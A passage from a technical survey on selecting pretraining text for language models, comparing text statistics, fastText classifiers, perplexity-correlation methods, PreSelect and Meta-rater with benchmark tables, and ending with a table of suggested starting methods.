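| Mathematics | Drops | Little effect | Often drops | Unreliable | Leave out the formulas and rescore |
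| Tables | Drops | Drops | Drops | Meaningless | Find tables in the HTML |
| Scanned books | Drops bad scans | Little effect | Drops bad scans | More parser errors | Compare the text with the page image |
| Fluent spam | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Score with a second model trained on spam |
| False statements | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Compare claims with other sources |
| Templated pages | Keeps | Keeps if scored singly | Keeps | Keeps | Compress pages from one site together |
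| Machine-written text | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Compare retention with human text of the same type and length |

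## Choosing between text statistics and trained quality scores

Fluent spam gets past every text statistic, which is one reason developers train quality scores. A trained score can reflect what a page is about. But someone has to supply the examples, ratings or benchmark results it is trained on, and any bias in those carries over to the score.

### Three kinds of trained score

Of the trained quality scores, a fastText classifier takes the least compute. fastText learns a list of numbers for each word and, in many quality classifiers, for each pair of neighboring words. To score a page, it averages the lists and converts the result into a probability that the page belongs with the wanted examples. This is still a kind of counting, but training picks the words and their weights. *Predictive Data Selection* lists the words that most affect scores from the classifier used to build DCLM-Baseline.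 "Why", "Question:" and "ELI5" raise a page's score, while "Posted", "Comments" and "Re:" lower it.

Other developers follow Penedo and colleagues in training a small neural network to imitate a large language model's ratings of educational value. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) reused the same 460,000 pages but had two different models rate them. The small network has to be run on the whole crawl, which takes far more compute than using simple word features. *MiniCPM4* (2025), on language models for phones and similar devices, gives this compute requirement as the reason for using fastText.

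A developer can also learn a score from benchmark results, without labelled pages. This requires either the losses of many existing models or a long series of small training runs.

### DataComp-LM's comparison on one pool

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) published the best-known comparison of selectors in *DataComp-LM*. They cleaned Common Crawl text with the RefinedWeb rules, then applied one selector at a time and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens from each resulting dataset. The table gives scores out of 100 on CORE and on the full set of 53 tasks.

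| Selector added to the RefinedWeb rules | CORE | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Pages that other pages link to most (PageRank, top 20%) | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Removal of pages with similar content | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Linear classifier on a neural network's features | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 | 15.0 |
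| Share of likely words (top-k average logits) | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |

The perplexity filter used a reference model with 154 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, books and research papers. It raised the CORE score by 1.5 points, more than half of the fastText classifier's 2.7-point gain, and did better than asking a language model about each page.

The classifier beat perplexity by only 1.2 points. In *AutoData*, the CORE scores of models of similar size had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 points between seeds, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't explore this variation enough. The setting also suited strict selectors, because the raw pool held 57 tokens for every token used in training.

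The choice of examples used to train the classifier mattered more than this lead. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, the best examples of wanted text were instructions with answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, which gave a CORE score of 41.0. Using Wikipedia instead gave 35.7, slightly below the 36.9 for the RefinedWeb dataset with no classifier. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the best score from 41.0 to 38.7.

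Later work shows limits to these results. A retrained version of the classifier did no better than random selection on *AutoData*'s already filtered pool. Mohri and colleagues found that large models with enough training do best on unfiltered text. Other groups have since beaten the classifier on Li and colleagues' own pool by using losses differently.

### Losses that track benchmark scores

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, start from public models instead of training new ones. They computed the losses of 90 models on pages from 9,841 websites and assumed that a model's benchmark error depends on a weighted sum of them:

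error = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + noise)

Here xⱼ is the model's loss on website j in bits per byte, θⱼ is that website's weight, and f is any increasing function. If no weight is negative and a developer samples training text from the websites in proportion to their weights, the training loss becomes the same weighted sum, so reducing it also reduces the expected benchmark error.

The method ranks websites by weight. For each site, it compares every pair of models and checks whether the one with the higher benchmark error also has the higher loss on that site. It then takes all the text from the top-ranked site, then the next, until it reaches the data budget. A fastText classifier trained on the chosen and rejected sites then selects individual pages.

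Better models predict almost all text better, so most sites look useful. For ARC Easy, the selected sites' losses explained 89% of the variation in models' results, but the plain average loss over all the sites explained 86%. A site's weight therefore depends on small differences between correlations.

Thrush and colleagues published a plan for their larger experiments before running them, which protects against reporting only the successes. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method clearly beat the DataComp-LM classifier on raw Common Crawl text, and the advantage grew with model size. It brought no benefit on the filtered pool, where the correlations ranged only from 0.23 to 0.33, compared with −0.07 to 0.32 on the raw pool. A developer can check this range before training anything, and a narrow range suggests that the method has little variation to use in selecting data.

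In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to single documents. Their method, PreSelect, measures a document's "predictive strength" as the share of model pairs in which the model that scores higher on the benchmarks also has the lower loss on the document.

Suppose models A, B and C score 40, 50 and 60 on the benchmarks. The table shows invented losses in bits per character.

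| Text | A | B | C | Average loss | Predictive strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cookie notice | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0/3 |
| Encyclopedia article | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 3/3 |
| Physics lecture | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 3/3 |
| Serial numbers | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 1/3 |

A filter that selects the two texts with the lowest loss keeps the cookie notice and the article, while PreSelect keeps the article and the lecture. Predictive strength doesn't depend on the level of the loss, so adding two bits to all three losses on the lecture would leave its score at 3/3. A perplexity filter would then rank the lecture last, below the serial numbers.

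The group scored 900,000 documents this way and trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 from each end of the ranking. They then used the classifier to select 10% of a pool of 300 billion tokens already filtered with the RefinedWeb rules, and trained models with 1 billion parameters. The averages below are calculated from the seven task scores in the paper, and the averages reported in the paper are about a point lower.

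| Training text | Tokens | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 29.0 |
| Websites chosen by Thrush and colleagues' method | 30 billion | 29.5 |
| Low perplexity | 30 billion | 30.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 30 billion | 32.1 |
| DataComp-LM classifier | 30 billion | 32.2 |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 34.2 |
| The whole pool | 300 billion | 32.6 |

A model trained on 30 billion tokens selected by PreSelect did better overall than one trained on the whole unselected pool, which was ten times as large. The model trained on the whole pool was ahead on ARC Challenge (27.8 against 26.8) and on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage (27.6 against 23.5). With 3-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, PreSelect still led the DataComp-LM classifier by 2.0 points.

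The weak result for Thrush and colleagues' method fits their finding that it doesn't help on a filtered pool. Shum and colleagues also used the method to choose about 1,500 whole websites, although Thrush and colleagues had found that choosing individual pages works slightly better.

PreSelect's choices need an audit, like any other filter's. Its filtering raised Wikipedia's share of the text from 0.36% to 3.12%, but it also raised the shares of two archives of erotic stories six- or sevenfold. Fiction may well help a model predict text, but a developer who doesn't want erotic fiction has to remove it separately.

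### Adding surface counts to trained ratings

Developers can combine text statistics with trained quality scores. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined 25 scores. Eleven were surface statistics, such as the share of words without letters. Three measured how closely a page's words and word pairs resemble those of books, Wikipedia or mathematical text. The other eleven were ratings from neural networks, including four new ones for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

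To find the weights, the method draws a random set, selects the pages with the highest weighted totals, trains a model with 18 million parameters on them and records its held-out loss. After 256 such runs, a regression model predicts the loss for untried sets of weights, and the method averages the sets with the lowest predicted loss.

The group then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens selected from SlimPajama, a mix of web pages, code, books and papers. The table gives their average accuracy on eight tasks. Random selection scored 43.78.

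| Scores combined | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four new ratings | 46.35 | 44.13 |
| All eleven ratings | 46.60 | 45.49 |
| Ratings, surface counts and resemblance scores | 47.01 | 44.65 |

Adding surface counts and resemblance scores to the quality ratings raised average accuracy by 0.41 points with learned weights, but lowered it by 0.84 points with equal weights. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of surface counts from that of resemblance scores. The gain with learned weights came entirely from general knowledge questions, where accuracy rose by 1.56 points, while common sense and reading comprehension fell slightly. These scores can therefore improve on good ratings, but a developer who simply averages them in may lose more accuracy than learned weights would add.

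The surface counts received 47% of the total weight, which overstates their contribution. Many of them are strongly correlated (above 0.85 between word count, sentence count and variety of words), so their individual weights are hard to interpret.

Rating the pages takes far more compute than finding the weights. By the paper's count, running all the raters took 1.4 times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The true figure is probably around ten times higher, because the pretraining figure includes every parameter, while the printed formula for rating uses the number of layers times width squared, which is about a twelfth of the parameters in a standard model. The FineWeb-Edu rater alone used about 1% of the rating compute and achieved well over half of the full method's gain, with a score of 45.76.

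In the same experiments, selecting the text with the lowest perplexity scored 41.53, more than two points below random selection. Low perplexity had beaten random selection or no selector in the other two comparisons, probably because they used different reference models. Li and colleagues trained theirs on trusted text and Shum and colleagues followed CCNet, whereas Zhuang and colleagues cite the method of Ankner and colleagues, who trained their reference model on the pool itself.

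### Exempting highly rated pages from the rules

Pipelines usually apply the rules first, so a page that breaks one never reaches the classifier. To measure this loss, Su and colleagues applied the C4 and Gopher rules and an n-gram perplexity filter to text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had rated. The filters removed 23 billion of the 127 billion highly rated tokens, or 18%.

They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, changing only which web pages had to pass the filters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

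| Pages that had to pass the filters | MMLU | Average of nine other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Only those without a high rating | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| None | 55.5 | 60.3 |

*propella-1* (2026) summarizes this result as an improvement in accuracy, which is true of MMLU, but the average over all ten tasks rose only from 60.2 to 60.3. The clearer benefit is a 22% increase in the amount of highly rated text, which matters when a long training run would otherwise repeat the same text.

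The exemption relies on the classifier being right about the pages it rates highly, but doesn't require it to find all the good pages. No single classifier finds them all. In one crawl, the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers agreed on only 10% of the pages that at least one of them rated highly, so Su and colleagues scored each page with three classifiers and used the highest score. This labelled 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 11% for the DataComp-LM classifier alone. Models trained on the larger selection scored 59.4 on average, compared with 58.4 for models trained on the DataComp-LM classifier's selection.

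### The case against classifiers

A classifier's score does not reliably measure how closely a page resembles the wanted examples. If it did, training on high-scoring pages should make a model better at predicting those examples. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models and several sets of wanted examples. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC Easy, but the loss on the wanted examples fell at first and then rose. For two of the sets, it ended up higher than with no selection. Both measures kept improving only when the wanted examples were the ARC Easy questions themselves.

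The explanation lies in what a classifier learns. An ideal one ranks a page x by the ratio

p(x among the wanted examples) / p(x in the pool)

Suppose news-style explanations make up 10% of the wanted examples and 5% of the pool, while worked exam answers make up 1% of the wanted examples and 0.01% of the pool. The ratio of the first share to the second is 2 for explanations and 100 for exam answers. A strict cut on this ratio keeps the exam answers and drops the explanations, although explanations are ten times as common among the wanted examples. The model then gets worse at predicting most of the wanted examples.

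To check this, the group split one set of wanted examples into tenths by classifier score. As selection became stricter, loss kept falling on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The top tenth also most resembled the ARC Easy questions, which explains how accuracy could rise while the average loss got worse.

Web pages selected by a classifier can be more useful for training than the text the classifier learned to recognize. The group built a large set of wanted text from the top 20% of a web pool, trained a new classifier to recognize it, and kept the top 1% of the pool by the new scores. After the same amount of training, a model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the wanted set.

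Classifiers did improve accuracy in these results, but their scores are tied to particular examples and benchmarks. When a collection of mathematical pages served as the wanted examples, accuracy on ARC Easy fell once selection became too strict. Style can also mislead a classifier, as *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* found. A developer who uses a classifier should test it on tasks unlike its training examples. Text statistics are easier to interpret, because anyone can see why a page failed a limit on duplicate lines.

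### Classifiers for other languages

Outside English, labelled examples are scarcer, and a classifier may not transfer between sources. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which covers an Arabic language model, compares fastText classifiers trained on different mixes of good and bad text. On one collection of web-archive pages, the first classifier performed poorly and the second only moderately. FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered version of FineWeb2, uses a separate classifier for each language, so each language needs its own examples.

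Strict selection from a small pool can also leave too little text to train on without repetition. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the test models train on 103 billion tokens, so using only the top 10% of the Arabic text required ten passes over it. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, ten passes are equivalent to one pass over about 7.8 times as much new text, which here is roughly 80 billion tokens.

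Scores learned from benchmarks don't replace a language filter either. When Thrush and colleagues selected text for a German test, the share of German in the selection rose only from 10.5% to 15.0%. The DataComp-LM classifier with a hand-chosen language filter ranked slightly better than their method across their eight tests, four of which were not in English.

### What to try first

The table gives a starting point for each situation. Every choice still needs a comparison with random selection from the same pool.

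| Purpose | Language and labels | Compute for selection | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model from a raw crawl | English, no labels | Processors only | Loose rules, then a published fastText classifier |
| General model from a raw crawl | Good public models and benchmarks, no labels | GPUs to score about a million pages | A fastText classifier trained on losses that track benchmarks |
| General model from a raw crawl | English, with ratings from a large language model | GPUs to score the whole pool | A small neural rater, combined with a second classifier |
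| General model from a filtered pool | Any | Any | Random selection |
| A training run long enough to repeat the pool | A classifier exists for the language | Processors, or GPUs for a neural rater | Mild rules, with highly rated pages exempt |
| Model for a small language | Trusted text, no ratings | Processors only | A language filter, limits set from the trusted text, and native readers |
| Code or formal proofs | Examples of the task | Processors only | Compression distance to the examples |
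| Finding copies or bad scans | Any, no labels | Processors only | The statistic that measures the fault directly |
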